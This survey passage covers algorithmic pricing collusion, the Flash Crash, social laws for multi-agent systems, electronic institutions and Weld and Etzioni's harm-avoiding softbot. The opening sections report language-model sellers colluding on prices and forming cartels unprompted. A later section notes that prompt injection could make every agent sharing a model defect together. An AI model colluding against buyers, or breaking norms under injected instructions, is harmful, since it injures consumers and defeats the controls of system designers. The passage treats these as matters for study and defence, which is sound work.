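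Twenty years later economists studied the same behaviour as collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level and punish anyone who undercuts. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning sellers set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The sellers could not communicate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. This response suggests collusion rather than a failure to learn to compete, which could also produce high prices. But the agents needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, far more than a shop could run in a real market, and they practised against rivals that were learning by the same method.

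### Language models as sellers

Language models weaken the objection about practice because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised March 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices for competing sellers. Before each round, each model received past prices and profits, along with its own earlier notes. Within runs of 300 rounds, the sellers reached prices and profits above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude.

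Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions substantially affected how high prices went. The models kept prices high partly to avoid price wars, which IBM's sellers had repeatedly fallen into. Fish and colleagues also point out that such agents are easy to adopt because a seller need not pay to train one for its own market. A shopkeeper could therefore unintentionally use a colluding agent and find nothing suspicious in its instructions.

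Other experiments offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Veras Neves and Bussmann found that two language-model sellers kept prices above the competitive level without being told to. The results differed between English and Portuguese, and the effect was stronger when the sellers communicated. In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, an informal experiment published on the forum LessWrong, agents in a simulated market had an optional chat channel. Models from every major developer used it to form cartels, and in one exchange an agent proposed that all sellers ask a price of 63 in the next round. But the prompt described each agent as a pure execution algorithm and told it to maximise its total profit, so the experiment provides little evidence about how agents instructed to obey competition law would behave.

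By contrast, a small consultancy study by Bagaria, Wai and colleagues, *Experimental Evidence on How Gen AI Pricing Agents Compete—or Collude—Without Human Input*, found that advanced models could set prices efficiently at competitive levels. They concluded that the risk depends heavily on how sophisticated the agents are and how often they interact. None of these results measures what language-model agents do in real shops, where there are more sellers, costs change and customers can leave without buying.

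In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) use a mathematical argument, not an experiment, to study what happens when two sellers take pricing advice from the same language model. The model has some tendency to recommend high prices, and a setting determines how closely its answers follow that tendency. Below a critical value of the setting, only competitive pricing lasts; above it, collusive pricing can also persist, depending on where the sellers start. Sellers who want consistent answers will raise the setting and may cause collusion in the process. Retraining the model rarely, on large batches of data, also makes collusion more likely, because it smooths out random variation that might otherwise return the market to competition. Identical agents made Huberman and Hogg's system unstable, but in Cao and Hu's analysis they can keep the market stable at a price that harms buyers.

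### The Flash Crash

The early researchers mostly described these problems as losses of efficiency and stability. Huberman and Hogg measured how far a system strayed from its best division of resources, and the IBM group measured profits and the value that consumers received. In one IBM model, brokers sold selections of news articles. During price wars they crowded into the most profitable categories and left readers with other interests unserved, which Kephart and colleagues counted as a fall in total consumer value. They also saw a larger danger, and thought it "imprudent to use the world's economy as an experimental testbed" for software agents. They wanted researchers to test agents and market rules in the laboratory before releasing them.

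Financial firms were using trading programs on a large scale well before anyone could carry out tests of that kind. On 6 May 2010 the main US share indices dropped by more than 5 per cent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. American regulators reported that September that a mutual fund company had been using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. These trades and the selling program's own sales raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

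Futures prices stopped falling after the exchange's computers automatically halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. How much that one selling program mattered is still in dispute. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whose deceptive orders they believed had contributed to the crash.

Dave Cliff of the University of Bristol had designed one of the best-known trading agents in the 1990s. After the Flash Crash, he and Linda Northrop, a software engineer, wrote a report for the British government's Foresight programme. They argued that the financial markets had become a system of systems, which many organisations had built separately and nobody had designed as a whole, and that people should expect such a system to fail occasionally. They regarded the crash as a lucky escape, because if prices had plunged just before the American markets closed, they would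 have had no time to recover and the panic could have spread to Asia overnight.

Cliff and Northrop also warned that people who survive a series of small failures come to treat them as normal, as NASA's engineers had done before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. They wanted regulators to borrow methods from safety-critical engineering and to build simulations large enough to explore how the whole market might fail. Kephart and colleagues had wanted similar laboratory testing, but by the time Cliff and Northrop wrote, the agents were already trading. Such simulations need realistic assumptions about the trading programs, which firms have good commercial reasons to keep secret.

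## Rules for societies of agents: robot traffic laws and electronic institutions

In the early 1990s, a Stanford project aimed to put about 100 mobile robots in a planned university building. Department members would each program their own robot, much as they used their own workstations. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) asked how such robots could share the building without getting in one another's way.

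A single programmer could in principle write the code for all the robots, but then adding a robot might mean reprogramming the rest. The robots could instead settle each conflict as it arose, by negotiating or by appealing to a central controller. With many robots, the controller might receive more requests than it could handle, or the robots might have to negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a compromise, which they called a social law. The designer fixes a restriction before the system runs, and each programmer obeys it and assumes that all the others will too. For example, under a traffic rule that every robot keeps to the right, no two robots meet head-on and none has to negotiate.

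### What makes a law useful

In their general model, which they first presented at a conference in 1992, an agent is always in some state and has a set of actions that can take it to other states. A social law is a set of constraints, each a pair (*a*, φ), where *a* is an action and φ describes the states in which the law forbids *a*.

A law can forbid too little or too much. To find a balance, the designer first picks the states that agents need to be able to reach, which Shoham and Tennenholtz call focal states. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that will take it to any other focal state, whatever the other agents do within the law.

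Two robots on a grid of four squares illustrate this. The robots act at the same time, each moving to a neighbouring square or staying put, and they collide if they end up on the same square. All four squares are focal. Without a law, a robot at the bottom left cannot be sure of reaching the top left safely, because the other robot may move there at the same moment. A law against all movement prevents collisions but also prevents the robots from reaching any other square.

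Now suppose the law makes each robot move one square clockwise at every step. It forbids standing still, and it forbids moving up except from the bottom left square, right except from the top left, and so on round the grid. If the robots start on different squares, they never collide, and each can reach any square within three moves. The law is useful, but it leaves the robots nothing to decide. Shoham and Tennenholtz wanted laws that left more room for planning, because a robot may have several errands and may prefer to do them in a certain order for reasons the law's designer cannot know.

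### Traffic laws for a warehouse

Their main example is a grid of *n* by *n* squares, which could represent the aisles of a warehouse or a supermarket. It holds *m* robots, which receive destinations at random times. Moving to the next square normally takes one unit of time and uses one of energy. The first move after a stop requires *c* units of each, where *c* is greater than 1. Waiting uses time but no energy.

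Traffic Law 1 is a larger version of the clockwise rule. All robots follow one winding loop through every square and never stop, so they need no sensors. On a four-by-four grid, the loop runs up the right-hand column, left along the top row, and then back and forth across the other three columns on its way down. A robot in the third column and the second row from the bottom must travel 15 squares to reach the square directly above it. On a grid 1,000 squares wide, the longest trip takes nearly a million moves.

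Traffic Law 2 does much better, but each robot must be able to detect others one square away. The law sets out a network of one-way roads over the grid, with neighbouring roads running in opposite directions. The first robot to reach a junction has priority, and if two arrive together, the one travelling along a column goes first. Robots may turn only a small, fixed number of times before they leave the roads for the block that contains their destination.

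Shoham and Tennenholtz admit that their rule for behaviour inside a block may look strange. A block is 2*m* squares wide. Each robot enters along the same row and waits there for slightly more than 2*n* time units. It then takes any route it likes within the permitted area to a fixed corner, passing its destination on the way and arriving in exactly 4*m* − 2 steps. Because every such route has the same length, a robot that sets off earlier is always closer to the corner than the robots behind it, so they cannot collide.

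If a trip would take *t* time units on an empty grid, this law guarantees that it takes no more than about *t* + 2*n* when other robots are present. A trip of length *n* can therefore take up to about three times as long. A long trip uses hardly any more energy, because a robot can switch off its engine while it waits. The guarantee holds only if the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of *n*.

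If *c* is small, robots can follow Traffic Law 3, which skips the long wait, and a trip takes about *c* × *t*. Shoham and Tennenholtz conclude that building robots that accelerate efficiently might matter more than giving them a sophisticated way to communicate. Traffic Law 4 adds separate lanes for different speeds, and Traffic Law 5 returns to a loop for crowded grids but lets each robot choose its route for part of the trip.

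The table compares the guarantees for a trip that would take 1,000 time units on an empty grid 1,000 squares wide. It leaves out smaller terms and assumes *c* is 1.5.

| Traffic law | Robots need to sense neighbours | Number of robots | Time guaranteed, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one winding loop | No | Up to almost 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2: one-way roads and a long wait | Yes | Some tens | 3,000 |
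| 3: one-way roads without the wait | Yes | Some tens | 1,500 |
| 5: a loop with a choice of routes | No | Up to almost 1,000 | 4,000 |

These are mathematical guarantees for idealised robots that move in step and never break down. Shoham and Tennenholtz present the grid mainly to demonstrate the approach.

### Finding a law by computer

They designed the traffic laws by hand and also asked whether a computer could find a useful law from a description of the agents and their focal states. They proved that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

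The proof shows why with an example in which an agent must pass through a row of states and can advance from each by any of three actions. Each action works only if the law forbids its opposite, just as driving on the left is safe only if nobody may drive on the right. Forbidding an action may help the agent advance from one state but hinder it at another, so the designer has to find a combination of prohibitions that lets the agent advance from every state. With 30 pairs of opposites, there are more than a billion combinations. Finding one that works is a version of the satisfiability problem, a standard NP-complete problem.

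The designer has to find a law only once, before the system runs, so a slow method may be acceptable. Shoham and Tennenholtz also looked for conditions that make the problem easier. They showed that if the number of transitions out of each state is limited, a computer can find a law in polynomial time under three more conditions: the number of focal states stays below a fixed limit, each plan always passes through the same sequence of states, and the plans are very short compared with the number of states. The computing time then does not grow exponentially with the size of the system. If the designer drops any one of these three conditions, the problem is NP-complete again, even with the limit on transitions.

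Their own warehouse does not meet these conditions. The limit on plan length grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of squares. A grid 1,000 squares wide has a million squares, and the logarithm of a million is about 20, but crossing the grid takes about 1,000 moves. Any square may also be a destination, so the number of focal states is not limited either.

Another condition may fit real robots better. If a robot's state consists of a few separate parts, such as its location, its orientation and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each part, the problem again becomes polynomial. Onn and Tennenholtz's more specialised *Determination of Social Laws for Multiagent Mobilization* (1997) gives an algorithm that produces traffic laws for any network that stays connected after losing any single junction. The general problem remains NP-complete even with more expressive laws,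 as Galimullin and Kuijer showed in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, where a law's conditions can refer to what groups of agents are able to bring about.

### When some agents disobey

All these guarantees assume that every agent obeys. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledged this at the end of their paper and asked, "How vulnerable is the society to rogue agents?" Under Traffic Law 1, one faulty robot is enough to cause a collision, because if it stops, the robot behind cannot sense it and drives into it.

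Some agents also have a reason to disobey. Under Traffic Law 2, a trip of 3,000 time units includes about 2,000 of waiting. An owner who cares only about speed would be tempted to skip the wait, even if the robot then obstructed others more often. Tennenholtz (1998) recognised that when different people design the agents, obeying a given law may not be rational for all of them. He proposed seeking stable laws, which no agent has a reason to break.

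*Robust Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2008) argues that incentives alone cannot always secure obedience, because for some objectives no law exists that every agent has an incentive to obey. Agents may also break a law by accident, for instance because they never received the message announcing it, or for no rational reason, as a computer virus might. Penalties can help, but in a large network it may be difficult to detect a violation or punish an offender in another country. The paper therefore examines how much disobedience can occur before a law fails to achieve its objective.

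In their model, a law is a list of forbidden transitions between states of the system, and each transition belongs to the agent that causes it. When an agent defects, its forbidden transitions become possible again. The designer then checks whether the objective still holds.

One example is a computer room at a conference, with one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Four agents take turns. Agent *a* needs the printer and a PC, *b* needs the printer and a scanner, *c* needs a scanner and a PC, and *d* needs only a scanner. An agent that has everything it needs must release it all on its next turn. The objective is that, however long the system has run, every agent will eventually have everything it needs at the same time.

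If *a* defects, it can keep the printer from *b* forever. If *b* defects, it can do the same to *a*. Both must therefore comply, but this is not enough, because *c* and *d* could each keep a scanner and leave none for *b*. The objective holds if *a*, *b* and at least one of the other two comply.

Ågotnes and colleagues define the resilience of a law as the largest number of defectors it can tolerate, whoever they are. In this example the resilience is zero, because a single defector can ruin the system, depending on which agent it is. If *a* leaves the room, nobody competes with *b* for the printer, and the system of three remaining agents can tolerate any one defector. If all four agents are present but each needs only a PC, the system can tolerate any two. The rule about releasing equipment is the same in all these cases, so its resilience depends on how scarce the resources are and who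 needs them, and a designer could increase it by buying a second printer.

Some safety conditions depend on which components comply, not just how many. For example, an engineer might claim that a system will not overheat as long as one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore also let designers write such conditions as logical formulas.

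In general, it can be very hard to check whether a particular group's compliance is enough to meet an objective, because compliance by other agents sometimes does harm. If the objective is to keep some event possible, another agent's compliance may rule out the only way it could happen. The check is much easier for an objective that must hold whatever happens, such as avoiding collisions. Further compliance only removes possible courses of events, so the designer can test the worst case, in which nobody outside the group complies.

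Robustness also conflicts with minimality, another aim in the design of laws. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000) proposed choosing between useful laws by their simplicity and by their minimality, which means forbidding nothing that the objective does not require. Ågotnes and colleagues point out that under a minimal law, every agent the law restricts must comply for the objective to be achieved. Unnecessary prohibitions can therefore provide a safety margin when some agents do not comply.

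### Rules that agents can break

Researchers who analysed robustness wanted systems to survive disobedience, but others thought that agents should sometimes be able to disobey on purpose. This second group usually spoke of norms rather than laws, and drew on legal theory and on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In 1993 Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot argued that law, computer systems and many kinds of organisation could count as normative systems, a view that *Normative Systems* later applied to the policies of information systems.

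Agent researchers usually credit Jones and Sergot with the term "regimentation", which means building a system so that nobody can break a norm. Under enforcement, agents can still break the norm, but the system detects violations and punishes or repairs them. A library can regiment a ban on borrowing rare books by keeping them in a locked room. It can only enforce the rule on returning other books, by sending reminders and charging fines, because it cannot retrieve a book that a reader has taken home.

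When norms are enforced, an agent must decide whether to follow each one. Dignum (1999), in *Autonomous Agents with Norms*, sketched an agent based on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model that could consider norms at three levels: its private norms, its contracts with particular agents, and the conventions of its society. Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues (2000), in *Deliberate Normative Agents*, went further and claimed that "intelligent" violation of norms can be useful. Their agents store each norm explicitly, rather than having it built into their programs as a robot's traffic law may be, so they can tell one another about it, adopt it and reason about it. An adopted norm becomes a goal about the agent's own reasoning, and influences which goals the agent pursues and which plans it chooses.

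By the mid-2000s this work had its own meetings. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008), in *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*, described a shift at one of them from a legal view of norms to an interactionist one, which gives more weight to norms that arise from interactions between agents. Shoham and Tennenholtz had already asked whether agents could find a law by trial and error when no designer could work one out in advance.

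Ordinary agent software took much longer to support deliberate norm violation. In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues compare seven earlier approaches and find that none lets an agent do all three of these things: add steps to a plan to comply with a norm, knowingly violate the norm, and choose a different plan because of the norm. By their account, only one of the seven works with unmodified BDI software.

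Their example is an agent that has to get to work. It can walk, use a ride-sharing service, drive or take the train, and train passengers must have a valid ticket or pay a fine. The programmer writes the norm as a small goal with three possible plans: buy a ticket, travel without one, or do nothing because the agent is not a passenger and the norm does not apply. The programmer then links this goal to the train plan at a point where the agent can still buy a ticket.

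Each option also has a description of its consequences. Buying a ticket costs money but contributes to the public good, while travelling without one risks a fine and a loss of reputation. The agent compares these descriptions using preferences the programmer gave it. It may buy the ticket, travel without one or drive after all.

Winikoff and colleagues avoid reducing this choice to money, perhaps because fines alone may not make an agent comply. If a ticket costs $3, the fine is $60 and inspectors check one passenger in 30, the expected fine is $2, so an agent that only minimised cost would never buy a ticket. The norm then works only if the fine is higher, inspections are more frequent or the programmer has made the agent care about something besides money. A train operator that did not build the agents controls only the fine and the inspections.

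Prohibitions on outcomes caused more difficulty. A norm might forbid an agent from being on a train without a ticket. To obey it, the agent has to predict which plans would lead to that situation, and standard BDI software does not look ahead like this. Winikoff and colleagues suggest forbidding the action of boarding without a ticket instead. They say that this often works, although it is not the same rule. An agent that loses its ticket during the journey would obey the substitute rule but still violate the original.

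The main argument for norms that agents can break is that designers cannot foresee every situation. A rule that is right in nearly all cases may cause harm in an unusual one, and an agent that cannot break the rule will cause that harm. Winikoff and colleagues mention people who went out during a complete COVID lockdown because they felt they had to see their families. Regimentation is also often impossible, since the designer of a market or a road network does not control the internal workings of other people's agents.

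The lockdown example also supports the opposite case. Health authorities wanted to prevent exactly those visits, and each family could regard its own as an exception. An agent that can weigh a norm against its owner's interests will sometimes break it for the owner's convenience. Other robots can then no longer plan on the assumption that oncoming traffic will keep to the right, and that certainty is what made Shoham and Tennenholtz's laws useful. Punishment also comes after the violation, so a fine cannot undo the damage if two robots have already collided.

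The case for breakable norms is strongest when violations are easy to detect and their effects are easy to reverse, as with an unpaid train fare. Regimentation is better when a single violation does lasting damage and the designer can block it, even if blocking it sometimes prevents a justified exception. Winikoff and colleagues' account of norms also depends on regimentation, because the obligation to pay a fine is itself a norm. It may need a further penalty behind it, and so on until there is a punishment that someone can force on the offender.

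### An electronic fish market

The best-known attempt to build such rules into a working system began in the 1990s, when Pablo Noriega, Carles Sierra and colleagues at an artificial intelligence institute near Barcelona modelled the fish auction in the Catalan port of Blanes. The auctioneer there starts with a high price and lowers it until a buyer accepts. The researchers wanted software agents written by strangers to be able to buy and sell in an electronic version, and they called systems of this kind electronic institutions.

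An electronic institution divides its business into scenes, each with its own rules about who may say what and when. In the fish market, sellers register their goods in one scene, buyers register in another, and the auction is a third. Buyers and sellers settle their accounts in other scenes. Every agent has a role. Some agents work for the market, such as the auctioneer and the staff who admit buyers and keep their accounts, while outside agents can only be buyers or sellers. The rules also specify how agents may move between scenes. For example, a buyer must register before entering the auction.

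Each outside agent communicates with the market only through a go-between, called a governor in the group's later software. The governor tells the agent what is happening in the scene and passes on the agent's messages only if the rules permit them at that moment. Like the KAoS policy services, it works without any information about how the agent reasons.

Suppose a buyer's agent has registered with 100 euros of credit and is trying to buy a box of hake. The auctioneer starts at 80 euros and counts down. At 72, the agent sends a bid to its governor. The governor checks that the agent is a buyer, that it is in the auction, and that bidding on this box is open, then passes on the bid. It would block a bid that came after the sale or a private message to another buyer.

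The auctioneer then checks whether anyone else bid at the same price. If so, there is no sale, and the bidding restarts at a higher price. Otherwise, the market checks the buyer's credit. This buyer can pay, so it gets the box and has 28 euros left. The seller can collect the money in the settlement scene. If the buyer had only 50 euros, the market would fine it for bidding more than it could afford and restart the bidding at a higher price. A buyer that could not pay the fine would have to leave.

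The fish market thus uses both methods of control. It regiments the conversation by making it impossible to speak out of turn, but it enforces the rule against bidding without enough credit by penalizing violations. The designers could have had the governor block such bids too, but they left them possible, which also preserved a feature of the real auction.

The governor checks the form and timing of messages, so it cannot detect a bad intention behind a permitted message. Suppose all the buyers agree outside the market to stay silent until the price of the hake falls to 40 euros, and one of them then bids. Every governor would let the bid through, and the seller would get 32 euros less than in the earlier sale.

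### The same rules for language-model agents

The enforcement that Winikoff and colleagues describe requires a programmer who can open the agent's plans, find the step where a norm applies and describe the consequences of each option. A language-model agent usually has no such plans. Its owner can describe the norm and the fine in its instructions, but cannot directly set how much weight the model gives them. The wording of a norm could matter as much as the wording of the instructions did in Fish and colleagues' pricing experiments. Because the owner pays the fine, it deters the agent only if the model's choices respond to the owner's losses.

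Regimentation is easier to transfer to language-model agents, because it doesn't depend on how an agent reaches its decisions. A governor can check a language model's bid just as it checks any other program's, as long as bids have a fixed format. Free text is harder to control. The governor can confirm that a message goes to a permitted recipient at a permitted time, but two agents could agree on a price in a sentence that seems to be about something else.

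An institution can avoid this problem by not offering a channel for free text. This would have removed the chat channel from the LessWrong experiment, but Fish and colleagues' sellers kept prices high without one. Sellers in any market may set prices, so a governor would have let each of those prices through. The institution would need a rule about the pattern of prices over many rounds, and someone to decide which patterns count as collusion.

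The causes of disobedience that Ågotnes and colleagues list also apply to language-model agents. A model may break a norm by accident because it misreads it, or because of a prompt injection, which acts much like a virus. But these failures can affect many agents at once. In the computer room where all four agents need only a PC, the system can tolerate any two defectors. If all four run on the same language model and read the same planted instruction, they may all keep the PCs they hold. A designer estimating how much disobedience a system can survive should therefore treat agents that share a model as likely to defect together.

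## An agent that must not do damage while obeying: the softbot and the First Law

Traffic laws and market rules protect agents from one another, but they don't protect a person whose own agent ruins something valuable while carrying out an order. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagined two such agents. A construction robot is told to fill a pothole. It repairs the road but leaves the steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A softbot (a software robot, which acts through the commands of a computer system) is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent. It does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without backing them up to tape.

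The title refers to Isaac Asimov's First Law, from a 1942 science-fiction story, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. His Second Law requires a robot to obey people unless that conflicts with the First. Weld and Etzioni mainly took this order of priority from Asimov. An agent should look for a harmless way to carry out an order, and refuse if there is none. They subtitled the paper "a call to arms" and warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers found a credible way to make them safe. They offered no evidence for this prediction, but it gave other researchers a reason to care about safety even if they thought losing a few files was unimportant.

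### Two kinds of constraint

Weld and Etzioni chose an agent that accepts any plan that achieves its goal without breaking a constraint, and they kept the constraint language small so that a program could check the constraints quickly. They rejected three alternatives. An agent that scores every state of the world and chooses the plan with the best result might have to examine every possible plan. Requiring the agent to prove in a general logic that each action was harmless would also take too long. Simple reactive agents, which respond to their surroundings without much planning, would need separate engineering for each goal and for each user with a different idea of harm.

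A `dont-disturb` constraint protects a condition throughout the plan. For the softbot, Weld and Etzioni wrote:

`dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))`

The symbol ∨ means "or", and the constraint applies to every *f*. Anything that is on tape or exists as a file must remain on tape or as a file, so the agent may delete a file only if there is a copy on tape.

Let *W*₀ be the world when the agent receives its order, and *W*ⱼ the world after its *j*th action. An instance of *C* is *C* applied to a particular object, such as one file. A plan of *n* actions satisfies `dont-disturb(C)` if every instance of *C* that is true in *W*₀ is also true in every world from *W*₁ to *W*ₙ.

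A `restore` constraint is weaker because the agent may make instances of *C* false while it works. Every instance that is true in *W*₀ must be true again in *W*ₙ, unless the goal requires it to be false. With `restore(compressed(f))`, a softbot can uncompress an old mail file to search it, but has to compress it again afterwards. If the user orders it to uncompress that file, it leaves the file uncompressed.

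`dont-disturb` constraints override orders because they protect against damage that the user would never accept. If the softbot can free disk space only by deleting valuable documents, it must refuse. Weld and Etzioni thought tidiness should not override orders, because a user who gives an order that leaves one file uncompressed probably still wants it carried out and would be annoyed by a refusal.

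Both constraints use the state of the world at the time of the order as their baseline, so the agent does not have to correct existing faults. Suppose a constraint protects all of Gore's files from other readers, but one is already readable. The agent must not expose any more of his files, but it can leave that one readable.

This choice also prevents contradictions. If constraints required conditions to hold at all times, a user could easily write two that no agent could satisfy together, and in general no program can detect every such conflict. An agent can satisfy any set of `dont-disturb` constraints by doing nothing. A user can even protect both "this file is readable" and "this file is not readable", in which case the agent must preserve whichever is true at the start.

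### What the planner does with `rm paper.tex`

The softbot's planner works backwards from its goal, looking for an action that would achieve the goal, then for actions that would make that action possible, until it has a complete plan. Weld and Etzioni added a test before each new action. The planner compares every effect of the action with every constraint and works out under what conditions, if any, the effect would break the constraint.

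Suppose the planner considers the Unix command `rm paper.tex`, which deletes a document. This would break the constraint because the document is not backed up on tape. The planner has four possible responses.

| Response | When the planner can use it | Result for `rm paper.tex` |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Not available, because the file existed at the start |
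| Confront | The effect happens only under some condition, which the planner can prevent | Not available, because `rm` always deletes the file |
| Evade | Something else can keep the constraint true after the action | Available: copy the file to tape |
| Refuse | Always | Available: drop the action and look for another |

To evade the problem, the planner needs `paper.tex` to be on tape after the deletion. Since `rm` does not write to tape, the copy must exist before the command runs. The planner adds this as a new goal and achieves it by archiving the file before deleting it. If the machine has no tape drive, the planner drops the deletion and tries something else, perhaps compressing large files. It refuses the user's order only if it finds no safe plan.

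The other two responses are disavowing and confronting. Disavowing lets the softbot delete a temporary file it created, because that file did not exist when the order came. Confronting would apply if a robot had to carry a briefcase to the office under a constraint that the owner's passport stay at home. Moving the briefcase moves the passport only if the passport is inside, so the robot would take it out before leaving.

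The test takes little computation. For an action with *e* effects and a constraint with *c* basic conditions, its running time is proportional to *e* × *c* (O(*ec*)). The softbot's constraint has two conditions, so an action with ten effects requires about twenty comparisons. Fifty constraints of that size would require about a thousand.

Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that the effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Each refusal leaves the planner with fewer options, which can save time, but it can also force a much longer search for a safe plan, and the planner may never stop.

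For `restore`, the planner first makes a safe plan for carrying out the order, without considering tidiness. It then goes through the plan, adds a clean-up goal for each mess, and tries to achieve these goals one at a time, abandoning any it cannot achieve. Cleaning up can make a new mess. For example, wiping a kitchen counter may drop crumbs on a clean floor, so the robot has to catch the crumbs or sweep the floor.

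This method can miss a tidy plan. If two actions would both carry out the order, the planner may choose the one that leaves a permanent mess and never reconsider it. Weld and Etzioni did not run into this problem in the cases they looked at. They said this was partly because most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible. They reported no systematic experiments.

Neither constraint lets the pothole robot make a temporary mess while absolutely forbidding a permanent one. A `dont-disturb` constraint that kept the highway clear would prevent any repair, because the steamroller has to stand on the road. A `restore` constraint would allow the repair, but a robot that has no means of removing oil would abandon that clean-up goal and leave the slick. The user could ask for a clear road as part of the order, but people tend to leave out such requirements because they seem obvious.

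### Assumptions and admitted limits

Weld and Etzioni assumed, as is standard in classical planning, that the agent knows everything relevant about the initial state, that nothing else changes the world while it works, and that every action has completely predictable effects. They also required each action's description to list everything the action changes, so that the planner never has to infer indirect consequences.

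These assumptions rarely hold on a shared computer. Suppose a colleague saves a new document five minutes after the softbot starts work. The document was neither on tape nor a file when the softbot received its order, so the constraint was false for it, and the definition allows the softbot to delete it. If the softbot wrongly believes that a file is on tape, deleting that file will also pass its test.

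Weld and Etzioni ended their paper with a list of open questions, the main one being how to weaken the assumptions of complete information and a static world. Diana Gordon later took up their challenge for agents that learn, and David Pynadath and Milind Tambe took it up for agents that are uncertain about the results of their actions.

Weld and Etzioni also admitted that they had not dealt with the use of resources. An omelette requires broken eggs, but a cook who breaks forty eggs for one omelette has done harm. They considered a constraint that would tell the agent to use as little of a resource as possible, but to obey it the agent might have to compare every plan, which was the computation they had tried to avoid. A `dont-disturb` constraint also can't be weighed against other goals, so the agent would refuse to lose one trivial file even to save a whole disk. They asked whether anyone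 could handle such trade-offs without the computationally demanding methods of decision theory.

The second half of Asimov's law, about harm through inaction, was even harder to implement. Weld and Etzioni suggested specifying which agents each constraint applies to. A constraint on "self" would cover only the softbot's own actions, while one on "Sam" would also make the softbot clean up after Sam and try to stop him from doing damage. But the softbot has no information about Sam's goals, so it might put away his tools while he is still using them, which Weld and Etzioni expected users to find extremely annoying. Such an agent might also turn down useful work and spend all its time checking for danger if it could not fully observe its world.

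### Whose job is it to prevent harm?

In 2009, some robotics researchers argued that Asimov's First Law is the wrong model because it makes the robot responsible for safety, although legally a robot is a product. After an accident, people look for whoever built the robot, gave it bad instructions or failed to supervise it. The researchers would replace the First Law with a rule that people may not deploy a robot unless the robot and those working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.

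They also doubted that robots could follow Asimov's law, because a robot could not reliably recognise a human, let alone judge what that person intended. Meanwhile, designers were neglecting simpler precautions. Robots often lost their radio link, but a routine to stop the robot or bring it home when this happened was still not standard.

In Weld and Etzioni's proposal, people decide what counts as harm and write the constraints, and the planner only checks its actions against them. Much of this criticism misses the proposal because it does not require a machine to make moral judgements. Weld and Etzioni also asked researchers to find a workable means of control before releasing agents. Someone who accepts full responsibility for a softbot still needs a technique to stop it from deleting the wrong files, and a professional standard does not provide one unless somebody has already worked it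 out.

The critics are right about the problems outside the planner. Weld and Etzioni did not say who should write the constraints, who should check that the list is complete, or what should happen after a failure. They asked how agent safety relates to software safety, an established branch of engineering that deals with such questions, but left the question open. Their method also depends on an accurate description of the world, which the critics thought robots lacked.

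### From listed constraints to a general penalty

The user's list also bothered later researchers. A book on safety in multi-agent systems reprinted the paper in 2009, but most later work on this problem came from machine learning, particularly reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues cited Weld and Etzioni as an example of specifying every safety constraint explicitly, which they called "labor-intensive and brittle". They wanted a general heuristic against side effects, which are changes an agent makes to the world that its goal did not require.

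*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already argued that such a heuristic might exist, because knocking over furniture is bad in almost any task. It suggested, among other things, penalising the agent for changing its environment, but noted that an agent penalised for any distance from the initial state will resist changes made by nature and by people as well as its own.

Weld and Etzioni assume that only the agent changes the world, so this difficulty cannot arise. Even if others could change it, the planner would not try to stop them, because it tests only the effects of its own actions. Only the extended version, in which a softbot supervises Sam, would interfere in this way.

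Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, returned to the omelette. A strict rule against irreversible changes forbids breaking eggs, however much the user wants breakfast. They therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward, so that at each step the agent receives

*r* − β*d*,

where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures the disruption and β sets how much disruption matters. Suppose an omelette is worth 10 and the broken eggs cost 2. The agent makes the omelette. If a short cut through a vase saves time worth 1 and the broken vase costs 3, the agent walks round it. This is the kind of trade-off that Weld and Etzioni could not express.

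Krakovna and colleagues then had to decide what to compare the present state of the world with. In one of their test environments, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. An agent that compares the present with the starting state takes the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, which would be irreversible. Comparing the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted causes a different problem. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt collects the reward, then puts the vase back to be smashed, because that is what would have happened without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compared each action with doing nothing at that one step, and projected both cases forward to catch delayed effects.

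They measured disruption by relative reachability, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states. Suppose there are ten possible states, and all of them stay reachable if the agent does nothing. If it pushes a box into a corner, it can reach only six, so the penalty is 0.4. If it pushes the box to one side, it can still reach nine, so the penalty is 0.1. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return exactly to the baseline, would treat both pushes as equally bad if neither could be exactly reversed.

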